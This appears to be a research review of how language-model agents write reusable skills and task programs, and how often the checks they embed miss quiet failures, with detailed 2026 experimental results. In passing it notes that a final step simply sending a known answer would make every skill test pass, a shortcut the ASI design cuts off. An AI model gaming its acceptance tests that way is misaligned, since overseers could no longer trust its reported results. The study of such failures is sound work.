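# How language-model agents monitor the tools and skills they build, and why they miss failures

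## How agents build tools and what they can still observe

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It reads an observation, chooses an action, and repeats with the result until it finishes the task or reaches a step limit. The observation may be a web page, a file, an error message or the state of a game. The action may be a click, a search, or a call to a tool, which is a function the agent can run by name. At first, people wrote these tools. Since 2023, agents have increasingly written their own, saved them as skills for later tasks, and in some systems left them running with no model checking each step.

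Tools break, though, and some are wrong from the start. When a script someone wrote gives an odd result, they usually recheck the script. It is less clear whether agents do the same with their own code, but several experiments from 2025 and 2026 offer relevant evidence. An agent that misses a failure may trust its own work too much, may never have received the evidence, or may have received it and done nothing. These causes look alike from outside, but a remedy for one does little for the others. For example, telling an agent more firmly to double-check results cannot help if it never got them.

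### The agent loop

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave the loop the form that later became standard. At step $t$ the agent holds a context

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

the full run of observations $o$ and actions $a$ so far, and picks its next action on the basis of that context. Their addition was a second kind of action, the "thought": a stretch of text that changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation, but stays in the context and shapes what comes next. Among its uses they list handling exceptions and adjusting plans.

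While it works, the model can learn about the environment only through some $o$ in its context. Yao and colleagues showed how much this matters by sorting failed answers to trivia-style questions by hand. Invented facts accounted for 56% of failures when the model only reasoned, and for none when it could also look things up. When it could look things up, 23% of its failures followed searches that returned nothing useful, and another common failure was repeating the same step over and over. The model was PaLM-540B, which has long since been surpassed, but any model run in this loop depends on returned observations.

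An observation can go missing even in the plain loop. A program called the harness passes the model's decisions to the environment and returns the results. *WebFovea* (2026), which describes an agent that works from screenshots of live websites, divides this round trip into four stages, all of which must work for a step to succeed. The harness must interpret the model's output correctly, and the intended action must happen on the page. The model must then receive an accurate account of what happened and have in view whatever it needs to see next. The agent keeps the text of its earlier thoughts and actions but only the five most recent screenshots, so older pages drop out of view even when all four stages work.

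### From a solved task to a saved skill

*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveys 124 papers and finds the word "skill" used for six different kinds of thing, including executable code, written instructions and small add-ons to a model's weights. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool as a single operation with a fixed interface, and a skill as a procedure of several steps packaged with a condition for when it applies, a condition for when it has finished, and a way to call it. Here, a skill is a procedure saved for reuse, as code or as written instructions, and its author is the agent or model that wrote it.

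*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) is an early example that later work often cites. In it, GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing programs. One component proposes a task suited to the current state of the game. GPT-4 then writes code for the task, with instructions to make the function generic and reusable, and the system runs it. The next attempt uses three kinds of feedback, which are messages about progress in the game (for instance, that a chestplate needs seven more iron ingots), errors from the code interpreter, and a judgment from a critic, a second GPT-4 instance, on whether the program achieved the task. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task. If the critic judges the task complete, the system stores the program in a library, indexed by a numerical summary of its description. For each new task, the system retrieves the five programs whose descriptions fit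 best.

When Wang and colleagues removed the critic, the number of distinct items the agent discovered fell by 73%, a larger drop than removing any other type of feedback caused. The critic also made mistakes, such as failing to recognize spider string in the inventory as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider.

Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, brought the same cycle to websites and made the acceptance test stricter. Their method, agent skill induction or ASI, runs as follows:

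1. The agent attempts a task with basic actions such as clicking and typing. No answer key is available, so a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, and only attempts judged successful go further.
2. The system cleans the record. It deletes steps that caused execution errors and shortens the agent's reasoning to about a sentence per step.
3. A model turns recurring stretches of the record into functions, replacing specifics with parameters, so that typing "satisfied" into a review search becomes `search_reviews(term)`.
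4. The system rewrites the original solution to use the new functions and cuts off any basic actions after the last function call. Without the cut, a final step that simply sends the known answer to the user would make every test pass.
5. The agent runs the rewritten solution on the website and completes whatever remains of the task.

ASI then accepts the functions if the evaluator judges the task solved, the run used at least one new function, and every call to a function changed something on the page. Only 15.6% of the attempts to induce skills passed this check. With ASI, the share of tasks solved on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on sandboxed websites, rose from 32.7% to 40.4%. Part of the gain came from the checking. On the shopping tasks, the agent solved 39.0% with written skills derived from verified programs, compared with 32.6% with unverified written skills.

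A "verified" skill has been tested only on the task it came from, on the same site. Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as the agent, wrote the functions and served as the judge, so a misreading of the task could go undetected at all three stages. A test at creation also cannot detect drift, a later change in the environment that makes a previously correct skill wrong.

Self-written skills do not always help. Jiang and colleagues report that on the SkillsBench benchmark, skills curated by people raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points, while skills the agents generated for themselves lowered them by 1.3. They attribute the contrast with Voyager to its confined world, where running a program shows clearly whether it worked. That explanation seems right but incomplete, since Voyager also relied on a language model for its final verdict. In some settings, such as customer service and high-frequency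 trading, agents cannot test a skill by repetition because actions cannot be undone and retried, as Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Better, Faster, Stronger*. Their system, SpeedRunner, skips the acceptance test and edits its library using records of past runs.

### Five clicks in one call

An invented example shows what happens to observations when an agent turns steps into a function. Each month an agent fetches the latest invoice from a supplier's website. It clicks through five pages, and after every click it reads the page that comes back. After a few months it saves the routine:

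```
def download_latest_invoice():
    click("Account")
    click("Orders")
    click(first_order_in_list)
    click("Invoice")
    click("Download")
```

When the agent clicked step by step, its context was $(o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, a_5, o_6)$, which contains the starting page, five clicks, and the page after each click. When it calls the function $f$ instead, its context is $(o_1, f, o_6)$, which omits the four intermediate pages.

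Usually nothing is lost. But suppose the supplier changes the order list to show the oldest order first, with a notice saying so at the top of the page. All five buttons still work. The function opens an order from three years ago, downloads its invoice and returns normally, and the last page reads "Download complete". The agent that called the function never sees the notice or the old date. If it had clicked the buttons itself, both would have been in its context after the second click, in $o_3$, though it might still have ignored them.

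Suppose instead that the site has logged the user out and the second click leads to a login page. The third click fails because there is no order to open, the function stops, and the agent receives an error message. This is a loud failure, meaning one that produces an explicit error. The outdated invoice is a quiet failure, in which the call succeeds and the result is well formed but wrong. The terms come from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), which tested agents by planting faults of both kinds in their tools. The loud faults included timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters, while the quiet ones included numbers shifted by 20 to 60% and lists with one entry dropped.

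A function's error handling can turn a visible failure into a hidden one. If the invoice function had caught the error at the login page and returned an empty result, the agent would have concluded that there was no invoice that month. The instructions in ASI forbid code that catches exceptions in this way and limit each function to between two and five steps. One effect of the ban is that a missing button still produces an error the agent can see, but the ban doesn't help with the reordered list, which produces no error.

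The agent that writes a function also decides part of what it reports. In Voyager, progress messages come from chat commands inside the code. The researchers put these commands into the basic functions and prompted GPT-4 to add more to the functions it writes. If GPT-4 leaves one out, later calls to that function give less information about progress.

Designers deliberately remove intermediate results so that the model has less text to process. Anthropic's *Manage tool context*, a page of developer documentation for the Claude models, describes one script that replaces five separate tool calls, with intermediate results that "never enter the conversation history". Elsewhere, the same documentation explains that the running code receives each result and the model receives only the final output. Anthropic's *advanced tool use* argues that a model that wants a count of error types in a 10-megabyte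 log file should not have to read the whole file. In BabyAI, a simulated grid world with simple instructions, Huang and colleagues found that an agent with learned functions ended up writing about an eighth as much text per task as one without.

The furthest step in this development is the task program, code that carries out a whole task without calling the model at each step. *ActionEngine* (2026) builds such programs for websites. Its executor works through the plan one click or computation at a time, and when one of them raises an error, the system can send that piece to a repair component and keep the rest. This works well for failures that raise errors, but if the program clicks on the wrong order without raising one, the repair component has no error to work from.

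Some designs let the agent observe more while a skill runs. *WebXSkill* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier systems for running code skills as black boxes, often without showing the agent the code, so that it cannot adapt when something goes wrong midway. Its own skills run in two modes. In grounded mode the agent makes one call and the system performs all the steps. In guided mode the agent follows the skill as a list of instructions, carrying out each step itself and looking at the page as it goes. On 154 WebArena tasks, GPT-5 did about equally well in both modes (69.5% grounded, 68.8% guided). The weaker Qwen-3.5-122B did better when guided (53.9% against 48.7%), though the margin is small, at about eight tasks. After inspecting runs by hand, Wang and colleagues attribute Qwen's difference to its poorer recovery from execution faults. The experiment measured how many tasks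 were finished, not whether the agent noticed anomalies, so it is only indirect evidence for the value of intermediate observations.

Another option is to save the missing observations for later. SpeedRunner records every basic action and result inside a skill call, and the coding agent that maintains the library reads these records between batches of tasks. Huang and colleagues say the records help it diagnose skills that fail silently. Because the coding agent reads them only after a task is over, it can fix the skill for later tasks but can't correct the task in which the skill failed.

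### From evidence to revision

Four things must happen, in order, for a failure to be fixed. First, evidence of the failure must reach the model or code that tests for it. Second, the model or the code must recognise the evidence as an anomaly, an observation that does not fit what the agent or its tool assumes. Third, the agent must diagnose the cause. Fourth, it must revise its plan or its tool.

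The invoice routine can fail at any of these points. Bundling the clicks keeps the notice about the new order out of the agent's context, so the first step fails. If the final page shows a file name with a date three years old and the agent still files the invoice under the current month, the evidence arrived but recognition failed. The agent may instead notice the date, mistake it for a download glitch, and call the function again. Or it may work out what happened and fetch the right invoice by hand, but leave the function unchanged, so that it fails again next month. In that last case the agent completed its task, and a benchmark that scores only the outcome would give it full marks.

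Experiments that score only the final result cannot distinguish an agent that never saw a problem from one that saw it but found no way around it. Kraishan objects that both count as failures, although they need different fixes. His study therefore records separately whether the agent treats a result as a problem, changes its next action, still reaches the goal, and keeps calling the same tool. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, separate detection from repair by calling the agent back to every failed program, including those that raised no alarm, to see whether it can repair what it had not noticed.

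The term "over-trust" fits when a model sides with a tool despite available contrary evidence. Researchers often use it more broadly, for cases where a model accepts a wrong tool output that carries no error signal. The term does not fit when the tool discarded the evidence, or when the agent noticed the anomaly but misread its cause. Even a model that clearly relies on a wrong value may not be over-trusting the tool. *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with many tools, found that agents never passed an error message on as an input to a later tool call, but reused plausible wrong values in 42.2% of the cases where a tool failed quietly. Whether that is over-trust depends on whether anything else in the agent's context contradicted the value. If nothing did, a careful person would have used it too, unless there was an easy way to check it.

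The idea of over-trust draws on an analogy with people who supervise machines. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of automation complacency, in which operators monitor an automated system less closely than they should. It arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. These studies are not evidence about language models, which can miss information for reasons other than divided attention, such as a function that never returned a web page.

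### Checks, monitors and alarms

If the model won't be watching while a tool or program runs, the code needs runtime checks, which test assumptions during the run. The invoice function could compare the date of the order with the current month before the fourth click and stop with an error if they differ, so the failure would no longer go unnoticed. A check that the Orders page had loaded would pass every time and miss the problem, so the usefulness of a check depends heavily on which assumption its author chooses to test.

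A monitor is any mechanism that turns checks or records into an alarm. In a system that runs unattended, the alarm brings the agent back. Two numbers describe how well a monitor works: its miss rate, which is the share of real failures for which it raises no alarm, and its number of false alarms, which are alarms raised when nothing is wrong. Neither number means much alone, since a monitor could avoid all false alarms by never raising an alarm, or all misses by always raising one.

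Rare failures make it harder to balance missed failures against false alarms, because even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a routine runs 1,000 times and fails 20 times, and its monitor catches 15 of the failures but raises a false alarm on 5% of the 980 good runs. The monitor misses 25% of the failures, and 49 of its 64 alarms are false. Whether that is acceptable depends on the resources each call to the agent uses and the harm a missed failure does.

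The environment may also change in a way that doesn't break the program, as when the supplier redesigns its logo. An alarm in this case responds to a real change, but the agent has nothing to fix. Cao and colleagues count such alarms separately from those raised when nothing has changed, because a monitor can be very good at detecting change but poor at telling harmful changes from harmless ones. They also measured the checks that agents write into their own programs under standard instructions. These checks missed at least half of the failures in four of five task domains.

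## Programs that run without their author, and the checks written into them

Once a task program runs with no model watching, the agent that wrote it learns of a failure only if something alerts it. Cao and colleagues measured how often the agent's own runtime checks do this. They let agents improve programs until the programs scored well, then froze the programs, changed the environment, and recorded which failures triggered an alert.

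### How the agents wrote their programs

The study covers five task domains. In the arcade games, the program steers a submarine that picks up divers and brings them to the surface (Seaquest) or guides a character up platforms to complete levels (Kangaroo). Craftax is an open-ended survival game. In service autoscaling, the program adds and removes servers so that a simulated online service meets its targets every hour. In AppWorld, a suite of simulated apps, the program compiles a daily report from sources such as payment lists and inbox threads, and a day counts as a success only if the whole report is correct.

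Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used the model GPT-6.1 Sol to write the programs behind the main results. Claude Code and agents built on five open models repeated parts of the study, mostly in autoscaling and AppWorld. Each agent ran its program, read the records, revised the code and tested the revision. In Seaquest, the median Codex session took 26 minutes and 44 tool calls. The programs became good at their tasks. In autoscaling, the Codex programs met the targets in about 15 of 16 hours, up from 0.7 hours before revision. A policy written by a person met them in 15.6 hours.

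A new version replaced the old one only if it performed the task better, regardless of whether its checks would catch a failure. *Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system from the same research group, which used a somewhat stricter test for accepting edits. An edit had to raise the success rate, or keep it level while improving a measure such as the number of invalid actions, and it could not make protected behaviour worse. Kintsugi's programs contained monitors and recovery rules, but this test also judged edits by task performance, not by whether a monitor would catch a new failure.

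Only some of the program formats in the 2026 detection study called for checks. In those formats, a program consists of ranked rules and the assumptions behind them. The agent had to write down everything a rule depends on, including the costs and effects of its actions, the speed of moving objects and the things that should not change, and write a check for each of these assumptions. The check runs at every step and returns "confirmed", "contradicted" or, if the assumption does not apply at that step, no verdict. An assumption counts as broken if its check returns "contradicted" at least three times in an episode and more often than "confirmed", although in AppWorld a single contradiction is enough. One broken assumption raises the alarm for that episode.

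### Changing the environment but not the task

The researchers then ran each frozen program in altered environments without its author. Each change broke a regularity that a program might rely on. In one version of Seaquest, the submarine's torpedoes destroy divers who are waiting for rescue. In one version of autoscaling, the field that used to show the percentage of processor capacity in use shows the idle percentage instead. In one version of AppWorld, payment lists swap the sender and the receiver. The program's actions remain valid under such changes, so it can keep failing without triggering an error.

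Cao and colleagues call all but nine of the changes "blind" because isolated model sessions wrote them without seeing the programs or their results. They kept a change only if a reference solution or independent successful runs showed that the task could still be done, so no program failed because a change had made its task impossible.

The unit of measurement is one program under one change, written $u$, over ten episodes (or ten days, in autoscaling and AppWorld). Let $J_u^0$ be the program's mean score in the original environment and $J_u^-$ its mean score after the change. The program has failed if it keeps less than half of its original score:

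$$J_u^- < \theta_u, \qquad \theta_u = \tfrac{1}{2} J_u^0.$$

A Seaquest program that used to make two rescues per episode counts as failed if it now averages fewer than one. A detector misses a failure if it raises an alarm in fewer than half of the ten episodes. The failure threshold of half the earlier average is arbitrary, but changing it has little effect on the miss rate. The checks in Seaquest missed 51% of failures with a threshold of 0.3, 52% with 0.5, and 57% with 0.7.

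For the repair test, the agent that wrote the program got one session per failure, whether or not an alarm had gone off, with a fixed budget of tool calls. It could run the program in the changed environment and revise it, but nobody told it what had changed. The repair succeeded if the revised program scored at least $\theta_u$. Cao and colleagues combine detection and repair in one number, the share of all failures that a monitor $M$ misses and the agent $A$ then repairs:

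$$\widehat{G}(M,A) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}|} \sum_{u \in \mathcal{F}} (1 - d_u^M)\, r_u^A.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of failures, $d_u^M$ is 1 if the monitor caught failure $u$ and 0 if it missed it, and $r_u^A$ is 1 if the agent repaired it. If there are ten failures, the monitor misses six, and the agent repairs five of those six, then $\widehat{G}$ is 50%. A high value means that the agent can repair many failures but isn't called to do so because the monitor misses them. A low value is ambiguous, because it can come from a good monitor or from an agent that cannot repair anything.

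### Which failures set off an alarm

Cao and colleagues gave the same execution records to two detectors outside the program, an outcome rule and a general monitor. The outcome rule raises an alarm when an episode's count of successes, such as rescues, falls below half the program's usual average. The general monitor learns from 20 normal episodes of a program how often each type of object moves, appears or vanishes, how each recorded number changes, and, where successes are visible, how low their count normally gets. It raises an alarm when a later run falls outside these ranges. Its rules don't refer to the mechanisms of any particular game or service.

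The table shows results for the Codex programs that contained checks. The "missed" columns give the share of failures without an alarm. The "needless" columns give the share of cases in which the environment changed and the program kept working, but the detector raised an alarm.

| Domain (failures) | Own checks: missed | Outcome rule: missed | General monitor: missed | Own checks: needless | Outcome rule: needless | General monitor: needless |
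|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (168) | 52% | 7% | 5% | 23% | 11% | 69% |
| Kangaroo (22) | 55% | 9% | 18% | 8% | 0% | 58% |
| Autoscaling (25) | 64% | 8% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 52% |
| AppWorld (28) | 89% | n/a | 61% | 0% | n/a | 40% |
| Craftax (8) | 0% | 25% | 0% | 32% | 7% | 100% |

The agents' checks caught all eight failures in Craftax but missed at least half of the failures in every other domain. When nothing had changed, they raised false alarms in 21% of Seaquest episodes and 10% of Craftax episodes, but none in the other three domains. In Seaquest, about half of the alarms that programs' own checks raised after a change concerned programs that were still working. Programs written by other models did no better on average. Those written by six other models missed 65% of failures in autoscaling, and those written by three open models missed 82% in AppWorld.

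The outcome rule's low miss rate is expected, since the rule nearly restates the definition of failure. Still, it shows that a one-line check on the program's own success count would have caught most of these failures, with false alarms on at most 5% of unchanged episodes. The agents had not written such a check. In AppWorld, the program has no success count to check because it cannot observe whether its report is correct.

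The general monitor missed few failures in the first three domains and rarely raised an alarm when nothing had changed, but it reacted to more than half of the harmless changes. In Craftax it raised an alarm on 68% of unchanged days, which makes it useless there. It also failed in AppWorld, because the changes altered formats, identities and nested structure that it does not record.

Cao and colleagues recomputed the alarms under other thresholds to test whether the agents' checks had picked up the failures but the alarm rule was too strict. In Seaquest, raising an alarm after a single contradiction, regardless of the number of confirmations, reduces misses to 11% but also produces alarms in 79% of unchanged episodes. Stricter rules bring the misses back up. The checks are contradicted in normal play too, so counting contradictions does not separate healthy runs from failing ones. Further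 rounds of improvement reduced misses in the autoscaling programs from 95% to 79% and then to 64% over three successive generations, although nothing in the loop selected for better checks.

### Repair when somebody calls

Codex repaired nearly all the failures for which its programs had raised no alarm: 69 of 77 in Seaquest, all 37 in autoscaling and all 55 in AppWorld. These counts include programs in formats without checks, which can never raise an alarm. The repaired Seaquest programs kept 81% of their original performance under the change, up from 5% before repair. Among programs with checks, the share of failures that were both missed and repaired, $\widehat{G}$, was 48% in Seaquest, 64% in autoscaling and 89% in AppWorld.

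In Seaquest, Codex repaired failures about equally well whether the program's call included a runtime report or was only a bare alert. AppWorld programs that Codex had repaired for one change were correct on 48% of days under the other changes, compared with 47% before the repair, so each new change would need its own call.

Weaker models could not always repair their programs. In autoscaling, 65% of the failures of Qwen3.8-27B's programs were missed and then repaired, compared with only 10% for Mistral-Medium-3.5 and 9% for gemma-4-31B. Most of the repairs by those two models failed. They did much better in AppWorld, at 69% and 77%. However, about one in five AppWorld repairs by each of the three open models left a program that did less than half as well as before in the original environment, compared with one of Codex's 58.

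Codex's repair rates are high compared with those in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), in which ten coding agents received chains of 20 requests drawn from the histories of 140 open-source projects. Agents started each request from the code they had left after the previous one. Hidden tests graded the work, but the agents were not shown the results, and they kept building on their own unnoticed mistakes. Without feedback, they repaired 8 to 30% of newly failing tests at the next request, compared with 28 to 60% after one message that verification had failed.

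Both studies found that a call helps a great deal even when it gives no details about the failure, but they differ on how much, probably because the agents could find out different amounts afterwards. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the agent could run its program in the changed environment and study what went wrong. In Cuadron and Gupta's, it had to work out which part of its code was at fault from a single bit of feedback. When Cuadron and Gupta named the failing tests, one message helped about as much as three rounds of rejection without details. The near-perfect figures for Codex therefore apply to an agent that can reproduce the failure, and are probably too optimistic for one that cannot.

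### What the checks left out

One Codex program for Seaquest shows how a correct check can miss a complete failure. The program's rule for pursuing a visible diver rests partly on this assumption: "Overlapping a visible diver adds one carried diver while below capacity." At every step, if the submarine overlaps the diver it is pursuing, the check tests whether the number of divers aboard has gone up. If it does not overlap the diver, the check returns no verdict.

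Then a blind change makes divers turn and swim away when the submarine comes near. The submarine keeps chasing but never overlaps a diver, so the check has nothing to test and returns no verdict in any of the ten episodes. Steering, firing and oxygen work as before, so the other assumptions hold. The program's rescues fall from 3.6 per episode to none without triggering an alarm.

The assumption stayed true throughout, but pursuing a diver no longer led to reaching it, and the author had neither written down nor checked that link. The records contained plenty of evidence of this. By step 1,500 of the first episode, the number of divers aboard was changing far less often than in normal play, and the general monitor raised an alarm in all ten episodes.

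To find out whether this was typical, Cao and colleagues kept the programs fixed and added "relations" to their checks. Each relation is one statistic of one recorded variable, such as how often the number of divers aboard changes. Some of the added relations were informative, meaning that they had separated changed from unchanged runs in other programs under the same change. Others were unrelated to the change. Adding informative relations reduced misses from 52% to 4% in Seaquest, from 65% to 4% in autoscaling (across the programs of all seven author models) and from 48% to 20% in Kangaroo. Adding the same number of unrelated relations left misses nearly unchanged, at 50%, 63% and 48% respectively.

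Choosing informative relations requires knowing the change in advance, which no author does. But chance worked nearly as well, given enough tries. With 32 relations drawn at random, the checks missed 4% of failures in Seaquest, 4% in autoscaling and 15% in Kangaroo. In Seaquest, the misses fell steadily with the number of random relations:

| Random relations added | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
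| Failures missed | 51% | 47% | 40% | 25% | 14% | 4% |

Most of these failures left traces in many places. To catch them, an author needed to watch more than a few mechanisms, but it did not need to guess the exact change. However, the random relations came from the general monitor's vocabulary, and their normal ranges came from recorded healthy runs, which the agents' own checks did not have. The experiment therefore shows that the evidence was in the records, but not that an agent would have known which statistics to collect.

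A short inequality explains why no alarm rule can make up for missing coverage. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of whatever a monitor reads in healthy runs and $P_1$ its distribution in failing runs. The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. An alarm is one such event, so

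$$\text{share of failing runs caught} \;\le\; \text{false-alarm rate} + \mathrm{TV}(P_1, P_0).$$

If the distance is 0.3 and the false-alarm rate is 5%, the monitor catches at most 35% of failing runs, whatever its threshold. To catch more at the same false-alarm rate, it must use different input.

The diver check returned no contradictions, but it also stopped returning confirmations, which would have been a useful signal if anyone had been counting them. Cao and colleagues learned the normal range of each check's contradictions from the 20 reference episodes and raised an alarm when contradictions fell outside it. This missed 61% of Seaquest failures, with false alarms on 3% of unchanged episodes. When they also learned the normal range of confirmations, the misses fell to 15%, with false alarms on 4%. They had picked these settings on the same data, so they then applied the rule unchanged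 to other programs. It missed 11 to 20% of failures for Codex programs in three domains, but 48% for programs from the six other models in autoscaling. A check that stops applying is a useful warning sign, though it is less dependable outside Codex's programs.

Checks in production systems also fail to anticipate new problems. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant agent that Wu built and operates, with 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks on its configuration and behaviour. The checks had prevented none of the 15 incidents that Wu audited, although checks added afterwards could stop 87% of them from recurring. The contrast is partly due to selection, because Wu collected only incidents during which every automated indicator had shown no fault. A person caught about 70% of the failures by reading the system's output, which is a kind of outcome check.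 Wu also found 67 checks that had passed for months without testing anything, because they were executing empty strings.

### Telling the author what an alarm is for

Outside AppWorld, the standard instructions did not mention that the program would run unattended or that an alarm would call its author back. They presented the checks as part of how the program plays, since in some formats a broken assumption also switches off the rules that depend on it. An agent could reasonably have concluded from these instructions that checks exist to help the program choose its next move.

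Cao and colleagues therefore ran new Codex sessions with one more paragraph in the instructions. They told the agent that the program would play without it, that the game might change without notice, and that it would be called back only if one of the program's assumptions broke. If the program stopped achieving its mission while every assumption still held, it would keep failing. They also warned the agent that an alarm in an unchanged game would call it back needlessly.

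In Seaquest, the 16 programs written with the standard instructions missed 69% of failures under blind changes, while the 16 written with the extra paragraph missed 6%. All 16 of these "informed" programs, and none of the standard ones, checked that the mission was progressing, for example that a new delivery of six divers followed the last one within a set time. When the researchers left out these progress checks, the informed programs missed 70% of failures, about as many as the standard ones, so their checks on mechanisms had not improved. With the extra paragraph, false alarms rose from 6% to 10% of unchanged episodes.

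AppWorld programs cannot monitor their own progress in this way, and the researchers had predicted that informed checks would still miss at least half of the failures there. Instead, misses fell from 95% to 0%, with no false alarms on unchanged days. Codex had found a different kind of check, in which the informed programs read the same information in two independent ways and compared the results. For instance, they tested whether a filtered search returned the same entries as fetching the full list and filtering it themselves. If the service changes the meaning of one call but not the other, the results differ. Compared with the standard programs, the informed ones were about three times as long, and their reports were correct on 96% of unchanged days rather than 100%. The 122 failures came from only eight different changes, so the 95% interval for the miss rate extends up to 37%.

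The same paragraph did little for three open models in AppWorld:

| Author model | Missed, standard instructions | Missed, with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 94% | 84% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 51% | 87% |
| gemma-4-31B | 86% | 100% |

Half of Mistral's standard programs raised an alarm every day, whether or not anything had changed, so its 51% is not evidence of better checks. Even with the purpose available, these models either failed to identify the checks that would serve it or could not write them.

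More detailed advice can make a monitor worse. When Cao and colleagues asked Codex for a separate Seaquest monitor without special guidance, the monitor missed 25% of failures and raised false alarms on about 1% of unchanged episodes. When they told Codex to record every kind of object and the range of every number, the monitor missed no failures but raised an alarm on 99.8% of unchanged episodes. Requiring Codex to try the monitor on normal episodes first barely helped. Each of those monitors passed Codex's final test and then raised an alarm on at least 90% of the unchanged episodes used for evaluation. The final test typically used six episodes, which are too few to show how much dozens of quantities normally vary.

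### What late and absent alarms cost

A missed failure goes on costing something for as long as the program runs. To estimate how much, Cao and colleagues replayed ten-day deployments from recorded runs. The environment changes before day 4. The first alarm opens a repair session at the end of that day, and the repaired program takes over the next morning. Each deployment allows only one session. The value of a deployment is its total task success over the ten days, relative to what the original program would have achieved with no change:

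$$V = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{10} s_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{10} s_t^0\right]},$$

where $s_t$ is the success on day $t$ and $s_t^0$ is the success of the original program in the original environment. If the program fails completely from day 4 and nobody calls, three good days remain and $V$ is 0.3. With an alarm on day 4 and a full repair, only one day is lost and $V$ is 0.9.

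| What calls the agent | Seaquest | Autoscaling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| The program's own checks | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| A monitor the author wrote on request | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| The general monitor | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| A call on the day of the change | 0.86 | 0.83 |

These figures cover failing deployments of Codex programs that had checks. Replacing the programs' own checks with the general monitor added 0.35 in Seaquest and 0.28 in autoscaling. Keeping the checks but replacing Codex with a hypothetical perfect repairer added 0.01 in Seaquest and 0.03 in autoscaling. In AppWorld, the standard programs' checks gave a value of 0.36, barely above the 0.33 reached with no call. The informed programs' checks gave 0.90, the same as a call made on the day of the change.

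Some of the loss in Seaquest comes from allowing only one session per deployment. The checks opened a session after the change in only 15 of the 61 failing deployments. In 22 they never opened one, and in 24 they opened it before the change, which used up the only call on a program that was still working. If these early false alarms carried no penalty, the value with the programs' own checks would rise from 0.46 to 0.60, and the general monitor's advantage would shrink from 0.35 to 0.21. An operator who allows repeated calls would therefore lose less than the headline figures indicate, but still a good deal.

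In Seaquest, waiting to call the agent after the general monitor's alarm also lowered the value, by 0.05 for a one-day delay, 0.14 for two days and 0.21 for three. In autoscaling, where the replay could also include programs that survived the change, the general monitor opened a session in 83% of deployments and the programs' own checks did so in 42%. The general monitor remained the better choice until a single session offset 3.7 days of normal output. The choice matters less for the weaker repairers. With Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B, the general monitor raised the value in autoscaling only from 0.38 to 0.46 and 0.47 respectively, because their repairs rarely worked.

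### How firm the numbers are

The main result is based on many failures, but a few kinds of change produced most of them. The 40 Seaquest programs had 295 failures in total, and five of the 25 changes produced 187 of them. Two of the five, the torpedoes that destroy divers and the divers that swim away, also account for 34 of the 87 failures that the programs' own checks missed. Without those two changes, the miss rate in Seaquest would be 41% instead of 52%. The repair result depends even more on a few changes, since three of them produced 102 of its 107 Seaquest failures.

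Cao and colleagues also computed intervals that allow for the small number of changes, pooling all programs with checks written under the standard instructions. The miss rate was 63% under the blind Seaquest changes (interval 40 to 83%), 50% in Kangaroo (8 to 100%), 64% in autoscaling (44 to 83%) and 84% in AppWorld (73 to 93%). The whole interval lies above 50% only in AppWorld. The claim that agents' checks miss "half or more" therefore fairly describes these experiments but may well not hold for other changes. The weaker claim that the checks miss a substantial share is much better supported, except in Kangaroo, where there is too little data to say much.

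In the AppWorld experiment, the definition of failure that the researchers had fixed before collecting data produced no failures. A second definition produced 18, below their minimum of 20. They settled on a third after seeing those results, so they could have chosen the definition that gave the most striking answer. To address this, they registered the third definition in advance and repeated the experiment with 16 new Codex programs. The checks missed 95% of 112 failures. Under a stricter rule about which changes count as feasible, they still missed 88% of 32 failures. The replication largely removes this concern, although it reused the same 12 changes.

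Of the 120 predictions that the researchers registered over the whole project, 69 held, 36 failed, 14 could not be decided, and one held for four of five author models. Many of the failed predictions don't bear on the paper's conclusions, because they concern side questions or early versions of the general monitor. The first version missed 42% of Seaquest failures and the second 20%, and the researchers revised both. The monitor in the final comparison had therefore been tuned on Seaquest over several rounds, and it had 20 reference runs per program that the agents' checks lacked. Comparing it with checks that an agent wrote in half an hour shows that the failures were detectable, but it isn't a fair test of the two ways of writing monitors.

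### Over-trust or an unstated requirement

In these deployments, nothing reached the author until an alarm did, so it had no contrary evidence to ignore before then. If over-trust played a part, it did so earlier, by leading the author to write weak checks.

Several results are evidence against the idea that agents miss failures because they trust their own code too much. When Cao and colleagues gave Codex unlabelled records of its own programs, it reported a changed environment for all 120 episodes from failing Seaquest programs and for none of the 80 unchanged ones. It judged the program to be failing in 94% of the failing episodes, and in only 9% of those with a harmless change. An author with too much faith in its own code should have explained some of those failures away. The researchers also asked fresh Codex sessions, which had not written the programs, to write monitors for them.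 On the 168 failures of Seaquest programs with checks, the fresh sessions' monitors missed 33% and the original sessions' monitors missed 27%, so not having written the program gave no advantage. However, both sets of monitors came from the same model, so this comparison would not reveal a blind spot that the sessions share.

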